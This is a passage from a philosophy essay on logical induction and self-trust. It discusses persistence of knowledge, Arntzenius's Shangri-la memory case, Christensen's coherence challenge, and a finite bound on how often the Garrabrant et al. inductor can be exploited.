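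A logical inductor can't keep forgetting things in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result *Persistence of Knowledge*. Suppose that the price of ψn will eventually settle near some number pn, and that a program can compute pn in polynomial time. Then the largest gap between pn and the price of ψn, on day n or *any* later day, approaches zero as n grows:

sup over m ≥ n of |Pm(ψn) − pn| ≈ 0.

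The reasoner can therefore be exploited even if she forgets each theorem for only one day, however late that day comes. She also has to remember how sentences are related. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three, she learns to keep the seven prices adding up to about $3, though individual prices may change as she finds out more.

This result seems to have little bearing on human forgetting. The deductive process keeps everything it has recorded, and the reasoner in the example loses money because she ignores a record that is still there. A person who has forgotten her dinner may have no such record. A bookie who remembers the dinner knows more than she does, so by Lewis's standard his profit doesn't show that she is irrational.

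In an example from Frank Arntzenius, which Briggs discusses, you lose confidence without losing any memories. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. You go by the mountains, and on the way you are certain of this. When you arrive, your credence that you came by the mountains drops to 1/2, because you would have the same memories either way. Briggs classes this as a failure to conditionalize, so you needn't defer to your later credence while you are still in the mountains.

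If the coin tosses were in the permanent archive, a trader could take 50 cents from you after every mountain journey by paying you 50 cents for a share that pays $1 if you came by the mountains. You would deserve the loss if you could consult the archive. If you couldn't, a credence of 1/2 on arrival seems right, even though you were better informed on the way.

### Why one reasoner's prices should agree

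Christensen asked why a person's beliefs on different days should cohere any more than a husband's and wife's. The traders give only a partial answer. They don't require any two days' prices to agree, since a logical inductor can post any prices on both. If a proof eventually settles each sentence, the drugged reasoner can be faulted without comparing her prices on different days. The waiting trader deals with her only when she has taken the drug, and it profits because her prices on those days are inaccurate in a way that a fast program can detect.

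Sentences that never get settled are harder to deal with, because no proof will ever show that a price for one was wrong. If the price swings between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader's profit from the swings counts against the reasoner only because the criterion adds up trades she made on different days.

Two logical inductors can settle on different prices for an undecided sentence, say 40 and 60 cents. A trader that could deal with both would make 20 cents a day from their joint account. This resembles the trade against Christensen's couple, yet neither inductor violates the logical induction criterion. Because the trader makes the same 20 cents whether the prices come from one reasoner or two, its profit can't explain why one reasoner has to agree with herself when two may disagree.

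I think the best explanation is still Briggs's reply to Christensen, that inference takes time. A reasoner's later prices continue a calculation she has already begun. That is a good reason to assess her bets on different days together, though the reason doesn't come from the bets themselves.

### A guarantee without a date

The most serious objection to using any of this as advice is that a guarantee about the limit provides no rule for what to believe today. Someone who thinks there may be LSQ in her coffee wants to know how far to trust what she will believe tonight. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an inductor as learning a pattern "in a timely manner" if, for any given margin, there is a day N from which its price for the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin of the correct value. They place no limit on N, which may fall long after her death.

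The reply that the criterion applies to methods of reasoning, and that she should therefore adopt one that no e.c. trader can exploit, doesn't rule out any price she might post tonight. Whatever price she chooses, some method of that kind would post it.

A better reply is that the particular algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues constructed does have a finite guarantee, though they don't put it in these terms. Since the combined trader gains at most $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, the weighted gain of any one copy can't exceed $3. With its weight of 2^(−k−b), the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can therefore never gain more than

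3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

Suppose the trader that sells overpriced digits is twentieth on the list and needs a budget of only $1. It can gain at most 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million. At 89 cents a sentence, the algorithm could make the drugged reasoner's mistake about seven million times. At one mistake a day, that would take more than 19,000 years, and each further place down the list would double that time.

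The objection is therefore a fair practical complaint, though it is wrong about what a theory of this kind could ever provide. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of predicting observations, which no computer can carry out but which has influenced practical methods of combining predictions. They also leave open how much faster an inductor could learn if it spent more time computing each day's prices. A good answer might turn the self-trust theorems into advice someone could use within a lifetime. For tonight's coffee, the person is better off with Briggs's formula, which gives her a figure once she can estimate how likely the drug is and how far it would mislead her.
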